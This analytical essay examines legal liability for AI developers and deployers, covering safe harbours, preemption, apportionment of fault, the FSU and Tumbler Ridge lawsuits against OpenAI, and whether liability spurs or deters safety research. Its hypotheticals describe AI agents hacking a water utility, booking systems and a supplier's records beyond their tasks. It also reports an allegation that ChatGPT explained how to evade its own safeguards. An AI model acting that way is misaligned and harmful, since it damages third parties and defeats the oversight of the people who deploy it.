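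In April, OpenAI supported the state bill that contained the safe harbor. "We support approaches like this because they focus on what matters most," it said, referring to the risk of serious harm from the most advanced systems (Quartz, 2026). In May, the company wrote to the state senate that "we do not support the liability safe harbor". It said it had testified for the bill because of the bill's approach to safety, had not commented on the safe harbor, and had been misunderstood.

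That explanation is hard to accept in full. Immunity was the bill's central provision, and the bill's sponsor had called it "an initiative of OpenAI", according to Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*. But the company had another reason to like the bill. OpenAI (2025) had asked California in a letter the previous August to accept the EU code or a federal agreement as proof that a developer was following state rules, and SB 3444 contained a similar provision.

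The bill never left committee. On May 22 the Senate sent it back to the committee that assigns bills, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). It may also have been unpopular. In a poll quoted by Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2026), 90% of people in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability. But the poll came from the Secure AI Project, which campaigns for stricter rules, and respondents might have answered differently if asked about exempting companies in return for audited safety precautions.

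Illinois instead enacted SB 315, with support from both OpenAI and Anthropic. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that it is the first state law to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Its safe harbour lets developers meet the state's requirements by following an equivalent standard, but doesn't protect them from lawsuits by victims.

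### A certified developer in court

Suppose a certifier approves a developer's model in March. In September, an agent built on the model is planning deliveries for a haulage firm when it breaks into a water company's control systems, and 200 people fall ill. The certifier had tested whether the model would attack infrastructure when asked, but not whether it would do so unprompted. In August, the developer's staff had seen an agent try something similar and exchanged emails about it. The victims sue the developer for negligence.

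If the certificate gives full immunity except for recklessness, the judge first asks whether it covers the version of the model that the haulage firm was using. If it does, the victims have to show that the developer knew of a serious risk and disregarded it. The emails are their best evidence, but they may never see them, because the judge might dismiss the case before discovery unless they can already allege recklessness in detail. Even if the victims get the emails, the developer could argue that its staff honestly believed the August incident was a fluke.

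A rebuttable presumption that the developer took reasonable care would be a compromise, but it may change very little. In many American courts, a presumption only requires the other side to produce some evidence against it. Victims suing for negligence must produce evidence of carelessness anyway, and here the emails would be enough to reach a jury. The presumption would matter more if the victims had no emails and relied on Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine. They would ask the jury to infer carelessness from the break-in itself, and the developer would argue that the certificate cancels that inference.

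A legislature can strengthen the presumption by limiting how victims can rebut it. In Texas, the maker of a product that meets a mandatory federal safety standard is presumed not liable for the design. The victim can rebut the presumption by proving that the standard was inadequate or that the maker withheld or misrepresented relevant information. In the water case, the victims would argue that a standard with no test for unprompted attacks was inadequate. The trial would then be partly about the quality of the standard, the sort of technical question Ball wants to keep away from juries.

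If the certificate is only evidence, the jury hears about it along with the emails. This is the usual American rule for companies that comply with safety regulations, and SB 813 takes roughly the same approach to audits. The certificate would help the developer show that it had tested the model carefully in March, but would do little to excuse ignoring a warning in August. The victims would have a good chance of winning, whereas under full immunity they would probably lose.

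The choice between these rules should depend on how thorough the certifier is. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a catheter had burst inside a patient's artery, and the US Supreme Court held that federal approval of the device barred his claims. The regulator spent an average of 1,200 hours reviewing each application for this type of approval. Nobody yet knows how thoroughly a private certifier would examine a frontier model.

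### What federal bills would do to state claims

The claims in *Riegel* failed because Congress had forbidden states to add their own requirements for medical devices, and the Court treated a jury's verdict as such a requirement. Congress had passed no such rule for prescription drugs, so in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) the Court upheld a verdict for a musician who had lost part of her arm after an injection, even though the federal regulator had approved the drug's label. A federal AI law could displace state safety rules while still allowing lawsuits, or it could end both.

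The draft Great American AI Act of June 2026 would mostly leave lawsuits alone. It would preserve "remedies available under the common law, including product liability claims", according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions*. But it would preempt state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models and replace them with federal rules on safety plans, audits and incident reports. The preemption would expire after three years. Large developers would have to hire federally licensed private organisations to judge whether their safety plans reduce catastrophic risks to an acceptable level.

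The draft's treatment of liability statutes is less clear than its treatment of common law, which judges make. If a state's highest court ruled that frontier development is abnormally dangerous, the draft would apparently let that decision stand. But if the state's legislature passed the Future of Life Institute's bill to the same effect, a developer could argue that the statute is void because it specifically regulates development. Trahan's office says the draft preserves laws about what happens once a model is deployed, but a statute about harm during testing might still be void.

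Developers might also argue that a verdict conflicts with a federally licensed organisation's approval. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court barred a claim over a car without an airbag, although the federal safety statute expressly preserved common-law liability. The regulator had deliberately given car makers a choice of restraints, and a verdict for the plaintiff would have taken that choice away. Congress could prevent a similar argument about AI by stating in the statute that approval sets only a minimum.

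The White House would go further in one respect. In its legislative recommendations of March 2026, it asked Congress to stop states from penalising developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models. If "penalising" includes awarding damages, a hospital attacked by a criminal using a chatbot could not sue the developer under state law, however careless the developer had been. By contrast, a draft bill that Senator Marsha Blackburn published the same month would let people sue developers for defective design and failure to warn.

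### Weak standards and unpaid victims

A certificate loses its value when the standard behind it becomes outdated, which can happen within months for AI. California's agency has until 2028 to publish its first criteria for auditors, and nobody knows what models will be able to do by then. Ball argues that private bodies can revise their standards faster than legislatures can, which is probably true. A safe harbour could also expire whenever the developer makes the model substantially more capable or learns of a new danger. Under that rule, the August incident in the water case would have suspended the certificate until the certifier had investigated it.

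Certifiers may also compete by being lenient. SB 813 bans payment that depends on the result, but a developer can still hire a different certifier the next year. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. The researchers assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the legal limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. The same arrangement could work for AI, but there are only a handful of large developers, so it would be hard to keep auditors from depending on them.

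Even honest audits may not test much. Under Illinois's new law, auditors check whether developers keep to their own published standards, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). Such audits can catch broken promises, but they would be a poor basis for immunity because a developer could qualify by promising very little. One of Ball's readers similarly sees no reason to make compliance conclusive when the companies that set the standard have money at stake.

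As with the state shields for data breaches, companies can end up doing only what the standard requires. In the earlier example, the certified developer still causes $20 million in harm a year. A further safeguard costing $2 million would halve that harm. If victims could sue, and one in four did, the safeguard would save the developer $2.5 million in damages, so the developer would buy it. An immune developer would save nothing by buying it. The certifier could add the safeguard to the standard, but only after somebody had invented it, and immune developers have less reason to try.

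Full immunity can prevent victims from suing, as it did in Michigan. In 1995 the state barred most product liability suits over drugs that the federal regulator had approved. A Michigan court later used the law to dismiss the state's own suit over Vioxx, a painkiller that its maker had withdrawn because of heart attacks and strokes. The legislature repealed the immunity in 2023.

In the 1980s, Congress set up a federal fund that compensates people injured by common childhood vaccines without requiring them to prove fault, and it gave the makers broad protection from lawsuits. The fund has awarded more than $5 billion and is financed by a tax on each dose of 75 cents per disease prevented. A similar fund for AI would answer the objection that immunity leaves victims uncompensated. It would also give developers a reason to exceed the safety standard if each developer's contribution rose with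 the harm its own models caused. SB 3444 and the RISE Act offered developers immunity without requiring them to pay into such a fund.

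## Who should pay when several parties contributed to the harm

A fund that charged each developer for the harm its own models caused would have to determine how much of each loss to attribute to that developer. Courts face the same problem whenever a deployer, a user or a criminal also contributed. Some proposals place the loss on the developer, as the Future of Life Institute's bill on catastrophes does, while ordinary negligence law divides it among everyone who was careless.

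### The cheapest cost avoider

The usual economic answer comes from Guido Calabresi, who later wrote the *Zuchowicz* opinion as a judge. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), he argued for putting a loss on the party that could have avoided it most cheaply, the "cheapest cost avoider". Under this rule, which has little to do with who behaved worst, a factory that could have prevented an injury with a $50 guard should pay for it if the worker could have prevented it only by working half as fast.

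Suppose agents built on one developer's model make ten million bookings a year and, as in the Australian fitness-class case, sometimes hack a booking system to get into a full class. If this happens 2,000 times a year and costs an average of $400 each time, the total harm is $800,000 a year.

| Who acts | Precaution | Yearly cost | Harm prevented if nobody else acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Watch the agent during every booking | $3 million | $700,000 |
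| Deployer | Block pages that ordinary customers cannot reach | $300,000 | $500,000 |
| Developer | Train the model to stop when a class is full | $200,000 | $600,000 |
| Booking companies | Rewrite their software | $1.5 million | $800,000 |

The developer is the cheapest cost avoider here because its precaution saves a net $400,000, compared with $200,000 for the deployer's. Once the developer has acted, only $200,000 of harm remains, so the deployer's $300,000 block would cost more than it could save. Having users watch every booking would cost more than the harm and defeat the purpose of having an agent.

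The answer would change if the deployer had told the agent to keep trying until it got a place, because the deployer could have removed that instruction at almost no cost. A user who knew the class was full and told the agent to get in "whatever it takes" would also be easy to blame. Lior told Axios that frontier labs are often best positioned to bear primary responsibility, but that companies hosting and deploying models may deserve a share when their choices contribute to the harm.

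If the developer always paid for all the harm, the deployer would have no reason to remove a bad instruction to the AI. A court could let the victim collect from the developer, then let the developer recover part of the money from a careless deployer. In the booking case, the person who lost a place in the class probably lost too little to sue, so the booking company is the more likely plaintiff.

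### When a crime breaks the chain

A criminal can prevent the harm more easily than anyone else, by not committing the crime. But the threat of damages does little to deter someone who has no money and expects to die or go to prison. The practical question is whether others who could have prevented the crime should pay too.

Courts used to be reluctant to hold a negligent party liable when someone else deliberately caused the harm. In *Watson v. Kentucky & Indiana Bridge* (1910), a railway had spilled gasoline in a street, and a man lit a match and caused an explosion. Kentucky's highest court held that the railway could be liable if he had lit the match carelessly, but not if he had meant to start a fire. Lawyers use the term "superseding cause" for an intervening act that relieves the defendant of liability.

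The modern rule is less favorable to defendants. Ramakrishnan cites the Second Restatement, under which a third party's crime does not relieve a defendant of liability if the likelihood of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct negligent. For example, a laboratory that leaves anthrax unlocked cannot escape liability by blaming a thief, because the risk of theft is why it should have locked the anthrax up.

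The rule doesn't make a company liable for every crime its product makes easier. For example, courts have held that car dealers need not check whether customers have driving licences. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns enough to steal from a crypto wallet. He thinks it implausible that the developer should pay merely for releasing a model that teaches well. He also rejects the view he attributes to some in the industry, that developers should never pay for misuse. He leaves open where the line should be.

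### The Florida State University suits

In April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University (PBS, *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*). Phoenix Ikner, the student accused of the shooting, has pleaded not guilty. The family of Tiru Chabba, one of the dead, sued both OpenAI and Ikner in May 2026 (Brown, 2026, *AI Companies Face Mounting Claims Over Real-World Harm*). Survivors have also sued, including Reese Gourley (Cross, 2026, *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI*).

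Another survivor, Madison Askins, alleges in *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (Askins, 2026) that ChatGPT identified Ikner's weapons from pictures, explained how to operate them, and told him when the student union was busy. She also alleges that it discussed how many victims it would take to get national attention.

OpenAI says ChatGPT gave factual answers that were widely available and did not encourage anything illegal. Reason's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026) similarly argues that the questions were "not obviously asked with murderous intent". That is a good defence of any single answer, since many students want to know when the union is busy, but it is less convincing for the conversations as a whole. According to CyberScoop, Chabba's family alleges that ChatGPT could recall Ikner's earlier chats, and that hundreds of them together revealed a threat.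 If so, OpenAI had information that the university and the police lacked.

Askins also quotes OpenAI's description of a system that sends conversations to human reviewers when users are planning to harm others. The reviewers can ban accounts and may contact the police. So the precaution existed by the time she sued, at least according to OpenAI. The trial would be about whether OpenAI should have had the system working in April 2025, and whether it would have caught this user.

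Whether the shooting broke the chain of causation depends on which failure the plaintiffs prove. If OpenAI carelessly failed to review conversations about mass shootings, the shooting is what the review should have prevented, so it cannot be a superseding cause. The connection is weaker if OpenAI carelessly made ChatGPT too flattering, because one would expect flattery to cause mostly harms other than murder.

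OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss three of the suits, arguing that it isn't liable for criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. The court does not appear to have ruled yet.

### The Tumbler Ridge suits

The Tumbler Ridge cases involve a user OpenAI had noticed before the attack. On February 10, 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, injured dozens more, and then killed herself. IT Home (2026), a Chinese technology news site, cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had banned her account in June 2025 after she repeatedly described gun violence. Employees discussed calling the police but decided not to.

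Victims and their families accuse OpenAI of negligence and of aiding and abetting the shooter. The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) reports that witnesses filed 30 more suits around the start of September, and that British Columbia's premier blamed OpenAI for leaving mediation. The province has since become a plaintiff. Weichel's *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (2026) reports that OpenAI responded with dozens of motions to dismiss.

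OpenAI also argues that the cases belong in British Columbia, according to *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting* (Proctor, 2026). Moving them there could save the company a lot of money, because Canadian courts generally cap damages for pain and suffering at less than C$500,000 per person.

OpenAI denies that it has the "special duty to warn" that a psychotherapist has when a patient threatens an identifiable person, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). That duty comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A student had told his therapist that he intended to kill a young woman, nobody warned her, and he killed her. The California Supreme Court held that the therapist had a duty to take reasonable care to protect her. Four years later, in *Thompson v. County of Alameda*, the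 same court found no duty to warn when a juvenile offender had threatened to kill an unnamed child in the neighbourhood. *Thompson* is a serious problem for the plaintiffs unless Van Rootselaar named her targets.

The plaintiffs would do better to argue that OpenAI helped create the danger, because that argument doesn't require a special relationship like a therapist's. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a Los Angeles radio station offered prizes to the first listener to reach a travelling disc jockey, and two teenagers racing to find him forced another driver off the road. The California Supreme Court upheld the station's liability for the driver's death. Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret* cites a Mother Jones report that ChatGPT told Van Rootselaar how to get around its own safeguards. OpenAI says the plaintiffs quote the chats selectively.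 Bot Mutiny reports that, by OpenAI's count, ChatGPT refused over 1,800 of her requests and suggested over 500 times that she get professional help.

An aiding-and-abetting claim looks harder to win. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court rejected such a claim over terrorists' use of social media because the companies had not consciously taken part in the attack. The Court was interpreting a federal terrorism statute, so the decision does not bind judges hearing state-law claims, but they will probably find it persuasive.

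A duty to call the police could also cost more than it saves. Suppose reviewers flag 20,000 accounts a year, ten of which belong to people who will carry out an attack, and police visits would stop half of those attacks. If each visit costs $3,000 in police time and distress to mostly innocent people, the visits cost $60 million. If each attack causes $50 million in harm, stopping five of them prevents $250 million in harm. But if the reviewers had to flag 200,000 accounts to find the same ten people, the visits would cost $600 million, which is more than the harm they prevent.

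Judge Jacqueline Corley has refused to seal the chat logs in full and has allowed only narrow redactions. She does not appear to have decided whether OpenAI had a duty to call anyone.

### A free model from abroad

Open models make responsibility harder to divide, as Axios notes. Suppose a logistics company in Ohio downloads a free model from a Chinese developer, runs it on rented cloud computers, and uses it to build an agent that schedules deliveries. The agent breaks into a supplier's system and corrupts its records, causing a $10 million loss.

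The developer might have prevented this most cheaply by training the model better, but an American court may have no power over the developer. In *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011), the US Supreme Court held that a worker injured in New Jersey by a British company's machine could not sue the company there because it had not targeted the state. Posting a model online for anyone to download seems to create an even weaker connection to a state. Even if the supplier won, it might struggle to enforce the judgment in China.

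The practical choice is therefore to make the logistics company pay, since it could have tested the agent, limited its access or picked another model. Suppose the free model saves the company $300,000 a year in fees compared with a safer American one, but adds $500,000 a year in expected harm to others. If the company has to pay for that harm, it will choose the American model. If only developers have to pay, it will choose the free one, and American developers will lose customers to rivals that no court can reach. The AI LEAD Act would make the deployer liable in the developer's place when the court cannot reach the developer.

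An American developer of an open model would be easier to sue, but it could blame the deployer's changes. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a university that carelessly fine-tunes a model to diagnose rare diseases. He thinks the original developer should not pay for a wrong diagnosis unless it had reason to expect carelessness. Courts treat makers of sound components similarly. In *O'Neil v. Crane* (2012), the California Supreme Court refused to hold makers of pumps and valves liable for asbestos in parts that other companies had supplied. Blaming the deployer is a much weaker defence if the model was already prone to hacking, or if the developer knew that users could easily remove its safeguards.

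The cloud provider usually just rents out computers and can't see what the agent does, so it should probably pay a share only if it ignored a warning or recommended the model as safe.

### When the most culpable party cannot pay

Suppose a jury finds the Chinese developer 60% responsible for the $10 million loss, the logistics company 30%, and the supplier 10% because it left a known flaw unrepaired. The developer pays nothing, and American states differ on who must cover its share.

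| | Share of fault | Joint and several liability | Proportionate liability | Missing share divided among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 60% | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Logistics company | 30% | $9 million | $3 million | $7.5 million |
| Supplier (the victim) | 10% | $1 million | $7 million | $2.5 million |

Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect all damages except its own share from any responsible defendant. That defendant must then try to recover the other defendants' shares. Under proportionate liability, each defendant owes only its own share. The last column splits the developer's 60% between the other two in proportion to their fault.

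Joint and several liability gives the logistics company a stronger reason to be careful. Suppose this loss has a 5% chance of happening each year, and a $200,000 safeguard would halve that chance. The safeguard would prevent $250,000 in expected harm, which is more than it costs, so omitting it is negligent. If installing it would free the company from liability, the company would save 5% of $9 million, or $450,000 a year, under joint and several liability, so it would buy the safeguard. Under proportionate liability, the company would save only $150,000 a year, so it would not buy the safeguard.

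The objection to joint and several liability is that it can make a company pay far more than its share of the blame. In *Walt Disney World v. Wood* (1987), a woman was hurt when her fiancé rammed her car on a Disney ride. The jury found Disney 1% at fault, the fiancé 85% and the woman 14%, and Disney had to pay 86% of the damages. Florida abolished the rule in most negligence cases in 2006. Texas compromises by applying it only to defendants more than 50% responsible, with a few exceptions.

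Florida's move to proportionate shares may not help OpenAI much. In *Merrill Crossings v. McDonald* (1997), a gunman shot a man in a Wal-Mart car park, and the Florida Supreme Court held that the negligent defendants could not reduce their share by assigning fault to the gunman. The legislature reversed that rule in 2023, but only for owners and operators of property. Chabba's family can argue that the 1997 rule still applies to a software company like OpenAI.

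In California, by contrast, each defendant has since 1986 paid only its own share of losses such as pain or the loss of a relative's companionship, even when another party committed a crime. Any defendant can still be made to pay all of the financial losses. In *Weidenfeller v. Star & Garter* (1991), a California appeals court let a jury assign 75% of the fault to a man who had attacked a customer outside a bar, and 20% to the bar. Suppose a jury awards a family $10 million for loss of companionship and finds a chatbot's developer 20% responsible and the gunman 80%. The developer would owe $2 million in California, but might owe all $10 million in Florida.

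### Contracts that move the loss

A developer can also use its contracts to pass losses on to its customers. A disclaimer limits what a customer can claim from the developer, and an indemnity commits the customer to reimbursing the developer's losses. OpenAI's December 2024 terms of use contained both. They capped its liability at $100 or the customer's payments over the previous year, whichever was greater, and required business customers to cover claims by outsiders arising from their use of the service.

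A contract between a developer and a deployer does not bind third parties, so a hacked hospital can still sue the developer. But suppose the deployer has agreed to indemnify the developer in full. If a court holds the developer 70% responsible for a $10 million loss and the deployer 30%, the deployer still pays all of it. The developer then loses its financial reason to prevent the harm, even though the court identified it as the party best able to do so.

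The best argument for indemnities is that they let two companies assign a risk to whichever can control it better, and adjust the price to match. A hospital chain buying a model can reasonably accept responsibility for who uses the model and which records it can open, but the chain can't sensibly price the risk that the model will hack someone, because it doesn't know how the developer trained the model. Bargaining power also affects who bears the risk. Several large developers promise to protect business customers from copyright claims, presumably because customers insisted.

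California already refuses to enforce contracts that excuse a company's own fraud or wilful wrongdoing, and its Supreme Court held in 2025 that a contract can't cap damages for wilful injury either. The Future of Life Institute's catastrophe bill would go further and void indemnities that make deployers reimburse the developer. A narrower rule would void them only for harm caused by how the developer built or tested the model, and enforce them for harm caused by the deployer's changes. The EU's product directive contains a limited exception that lets a manufacturer agree not to seek reimbursement from a small software supplier.

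### If the attacker could have used another model

A developer may admit that a criminal used its model but argue that the criminal could have got the same help elsewhere. OpenAI has evidence for this argument in the Tumbler Ridge cases. According to IT Home, OpenAI says that Van Rootselaar complained about the newer ChatGPT and said she would switch to other AI tools, and that her use then fell by more than 90%. This evidence could defeat a claim that ChatGPT helped her plan the attack. It is a much weaker defense against the claim that OpenAI should have called the police in June 2025, because a police visit might have stopped her whichever chatbot she used later.

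Nobody knows what the police would have done. As in the *Zuchowicz* overdose case, a court might excuse that uncertainty if the carelessness were clear. Ramakrishnan also cites *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), in which a captain did not turn back to search for a sailor who had fallen overboard and had last been seen more than five hours earlier. A federal appeals court awarded full damages, even though a search might well have failed. But the captain clearly had a duty to attempt a rescue, while OpenAI denies that it had a duty to call anyone.

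Whether a developer should be excused because the criminal could have got the same information elsewhere depends on the other source. If the criminal could have found it in a library book, a chatbot that withheld it would not have prevented the harm. If he could only have got it from another careless developer's model, accepting the excuse would let every careless developer blame the others, and the victim would get nothing from any of them. Courts have rejected a similar excuse where two fires merged and either alone would have destroyed the plaintiff's property.

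Sometimes the victim can't show which model the attacker used. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can log each request, but it can't log how people use copies they have downloaded. Ramakrishnan points out that publishing a model can therefore reduce a developer's exposure to lawsuits while increasing the risk of misuse.

In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), women whose mothers had taken a harmful drug during pregnancy could not identify which company had made the pills. The California Supreme Court let them recover from the makers according to market share. Under the same rule, if an attacker used one of three open models with 50%, 30% and 20% of downloads, and no one could tell which, their developers would pay $5 million, $3 million and $2 million of a $10 million loss. But unlike the pills, which were all made to the same formula, models differ in their safeguards.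 Attackers will prefer the model with the weakest safeguards, so download shares could badly misstate each developer's share of the harm.

### Finding out who can prevent harm most cheaply

The figures in the booking table are invented, but a developer and a deployer could measure real ones. They could run thousands of bookings on a copy of a booking site, changing one safeguard at a time, and record the break-ins, the failed bookings and the cost of each safeguard. They could then test two safeguards together to see whether the second still prevents enough harm to justify its cost. For agents built on open models, they would also need to test whether the developer's safeguards still work after the changes that deployers commonly make.

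To measure how much a model contributes to misuse, researchers could give similar volunteers a harmless stand-in for a criminal task and compare those using the model with those using a search engine or a rival model. If the model hardly helps, making its developer pay will prevent few crimes. The most useful evidence on whether reporting users to the police prevents harm would be how many flagged users later hurt someone and how often a police visit stopped one from doing so. OpenAI could supply the list of flagged accounts, but only the police know what happened afterwards.

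## Does liability make companies more careful, or more secretive?

A developer that runs tests like these may be producing evidence against itself. If it finds that one cheap safeguard would have stopped most break-ins, the next victim's lawyer can demand the results and show them to a jury. The threat of lawsuits might therefore push a developer to fix its models, or to avoid learning what is wrong with them. Economists have studied how liability affects safety and innovation in medicine and aviation, but there seems to be no comparable study of AI companies.

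### Hospitals, aircraft and implants

Between 2003 and 2005, several American states capped what malpractice victims could recover for losses such as pain and suffering. Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black's *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law* (2022) compares five of those states, including Texas and Florida, with states that had not changed their law, to test whether hospitals became less safe once lawsuits cost them less. It measures safety by the rates of largely preventable events, such as a surgeon leaving a sponge inside a patient. Safety gradually got worse in the states with caps relative to the others, even for events that seldom lead to lawsuits, such as infections from catheters. This suggests that hospitals relaxed their safety efforts in general.

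Five states is a small sample, and other research on medicine has found less deterrence. In *Defensive Medicine* (2019), Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber studied American military hospitals, where soldiers on active duty could not sue for careless treatment but their families could. Immunity from lawsuits lowered spending on hospital care by about 5% and had no measurable effect on patients' health. The two findings may be compatible, because comparing soldiers with their families mostly reveals choices that doctors make for each patient, such as ordering another scan, rather than precautions that protect both groups, such as sterilising equipment.

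A developer resembles the hospital more than the individual doctor, because its testing and training affect everyone its model interacts with. Insurance pays most malpractice awards, and premiums often depend little on a doctor's own record, yet the caps still seem to have mattered, which is encouraging. But hospitals injure people often and know many of the precautions that work, so the study is better evidence about everyday harm from AI, such as bad medical advice, than about catastrophes.

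In aviation, however, less liability seems to have led to fewer accidents. In 1994 Congress barred most lawsuits against the makers of small aircraft over planes more than 18 years old. *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012), by Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok, compared accidents before and after planes passed that age and found that the chance of an accident fell by about 14% when the maker could no longer be sued.

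The makers had designed and sold those planes many years earlier, so the law could hardly have changed how carefully they built them. It changed the behaviour of owners and pilots, who could no longer expect the maker to pay, so they retired old planes, flew less at night and filed more flight plans. This is a good reason to leave some of the loss with a business that gives an AI agent access to its bank account and never checks on it. But it doesn't justify leaving the loss with a stranger whom the agent hacks, and it is little help in predicting how carefully developers would train their models.

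Liability can also drive useful suppliers out of a market. In the 1980s, Vitek sold jaw implants that broke up inside patients. Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, and the patients sued DuPont, which had supplied about five cents' worth of Teflon for each implant. DuPont and other large suppliers responded by restricting sales of materials for permanent implants. In *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical technologies. Implant patents fell by about 36% relative to the others, while patents for the materials did not fall significantly.

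DuPont could give up implants because they were a tiny part of its business. A frontier developer can't give up AI so easily, but a cloud provider might stop hosting risky models, and a volunteer might stop publishing code. We also can't tell from patent counts whether the lost implants would have been safe. For manufacturers, W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore found in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (1993) that low and moderate liability costs were associated with more innovation, and only very high costs with less.

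### What companies changed after the chatbot suits

Several AI companies made their chatbots safer around the time that families began to sue.

| Date | Change | What had just happened |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Character.AI announces a pop-up with a crisis line | Megan Garcia sued the same day |
| April 2025 | OpenAI withdraws an update that made ChatGPT too flattering | Users complained |
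| August 2025 | Meta restricts its chatbots' conversations with teenagers about self-harm and romance | The press published its internal rules, and a senator opened an inquiry |
| September 2025 | OpenAI adds parental controls | The Raines had sued a month earlier, and federal regulators had opened an inquiry |
| November 2025 | Character.AI ends open-ended chats for users under 18 | It faced several lawsuits, the same federal inquiry and a new California law |

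The timing suggests that Garcia's lawsuit prompted the crisis pop-up, or at least its announcement. The other changes are harder to credit to lawsuits. Meta acted within about two weeks of the press report, when most of the pressure came from journalists and politicians, and OpenAI withdrew the update that made its chatbot flatter users months before the Raines sued. By late 2025, Character.AI faced so many kinds of pressure that outsiders can't tell which mattered most.

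Publicity can change what companies build. In *Risk-Mitigating Technologies* (2021), Galasso and Luo found that inventors patented more radiation-reducing technology, relative to other medical devices, after widespread news coverage in late 2009 of CT scanners that had given patients too much radiation. Those accidents also led to lawsuits and a regulator's investigation, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of publicity.

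Lawsuits create publicity too. Ramakrishnan cites research suggesting that the damage litigation does to a company's reputation is often a stronger deterrent than the money lost in court. He also cites evidence that lawyers investigating car accidents have helped bring about recalls. This is an argument for negligence over strict liability, because plaintiffs who have to prove carelessness have more reason to look for it and publicise it. He does not think the argument justifies making injured people prove more, partly because they would unfairly have to pay for an investigation that benefits everyone else. Plaintiffs in the chatbot suits have looked for evidence of fault anyway, because it can increase their damages.

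A court could also order changes directly. Tech Justice Law, a legal organisation involved in the litigation over ChatGPT, says one of the coordinated suits seeks an injunction as well as damages. It accuses OpenAI of a strategy of releasing powerful products to the public and learning from what happens. That strategy does produce information about risks, but it does so by exposing users to them.

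### Anthropic's warning to investors

Anthropic's 2026 share offering shows how a different kind of liability, to investors, affects what companies disclose. A company that sells shares to the American public may have to compensate investors if its registration statement leaves out an important risk, and it generally can't defend itself by showing that it was careful. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risk factors among the 335 pages of Anthropic's October filing. SpaceX's filing had 38 pages of risk factors among more than 250.

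Reuters' *Anthropic Says Rogue AI Agents Pose Uncertain Legal Risk For Company* (2026) had already described the warning about agents in September. Anthropic's agents have deep access to customers' systems and can run on their own for days, and the company says customers and users might sue over what the agents do. An agent could delete data or make payments that are hard to reverse, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*. Anthropic also warns that its contracts' limits on liability may not be "enforceable or adequate". It doesn't know whether the law will treat an agent's actions as a product or a service, or when those actions will bind the company that deployed the agent.

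Regulators have not settled these questions either. Free Press Journal reports that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, rejected the idea that AI agents "break loose" and suggested that developers, or the users who instruct the agents, would be liable. But he also asked whether an innocent user should pay for a result that nobody foresaw.

The filing is good evidence that Anthropic's lawyers take liability for agents seriously, but weak evidence that liability has made the agents safer, because adding a warning costs far less than changing how a model behaves. A company will also list remote risks beside likely ones to protect itself from investor lawsuits. Still, securities law gets companies to disclose dangers they would rather not advertise, because they can be punished for leaving them out. Under tort law, a company is usually liable for the injury itself, so describing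 a danger may only help the people it injures win their case.

### Why a developer might prefer not to know

This problem is Ramakrishnan's main reason for doubting that liability alone can govern frontier AI. A company that investigates its product can use the investigation as evidence of care. But the same records can show that the product caused an injury and that the company knew of the risk, which may lead to punitive damages. He accepts that companies also hide bad news from customers and competitors, so liability worsens a problem that would exist anyway.

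Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a flaw that will cause $100 million in harm. A $1 million study would reveal the flaw, and repairing it would cost another $10 million. Without the study, victims could trace 10% of the harm to the developer. If the developer ran the study, victims could obtain its results through the court and trace 60% of any remaining harm.

| | No study | Study, and the repair halves the harm | Study, and the repair prevents all the harm |
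|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost to society, including precautions | $20 million | $13 million | $3 million |
| Expected cost to the developer | $2 million | $9 million | $3 million |

The developer does best by skipping the study, even if the repair would work perfectly. That would change if victims had a better chance of winning without the study. If they could trace 30% of the harm, skipping the study would cost the developer $6 million, so it would pay for the study if it expected a complete repair, but not if it expected the repair only to halve the harm. Developers are therefore most tempted to avoid studying dangers that nobody knows how to fix, which include some of the worst that frontier AI may pose.

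In the example, two ways of helping victims also affect companies differently. A rule that lets victims infer carelessness from the accident, like the malfunction doctrine, increases what a company pays if it stays ignorant of the risks. A rule that only gives victims access to the company's research can discourage the company from doing that research. Courts that order disclosure, as the new European rules require, can reduce this side effect by also presuming a defect when the evidence is missing.

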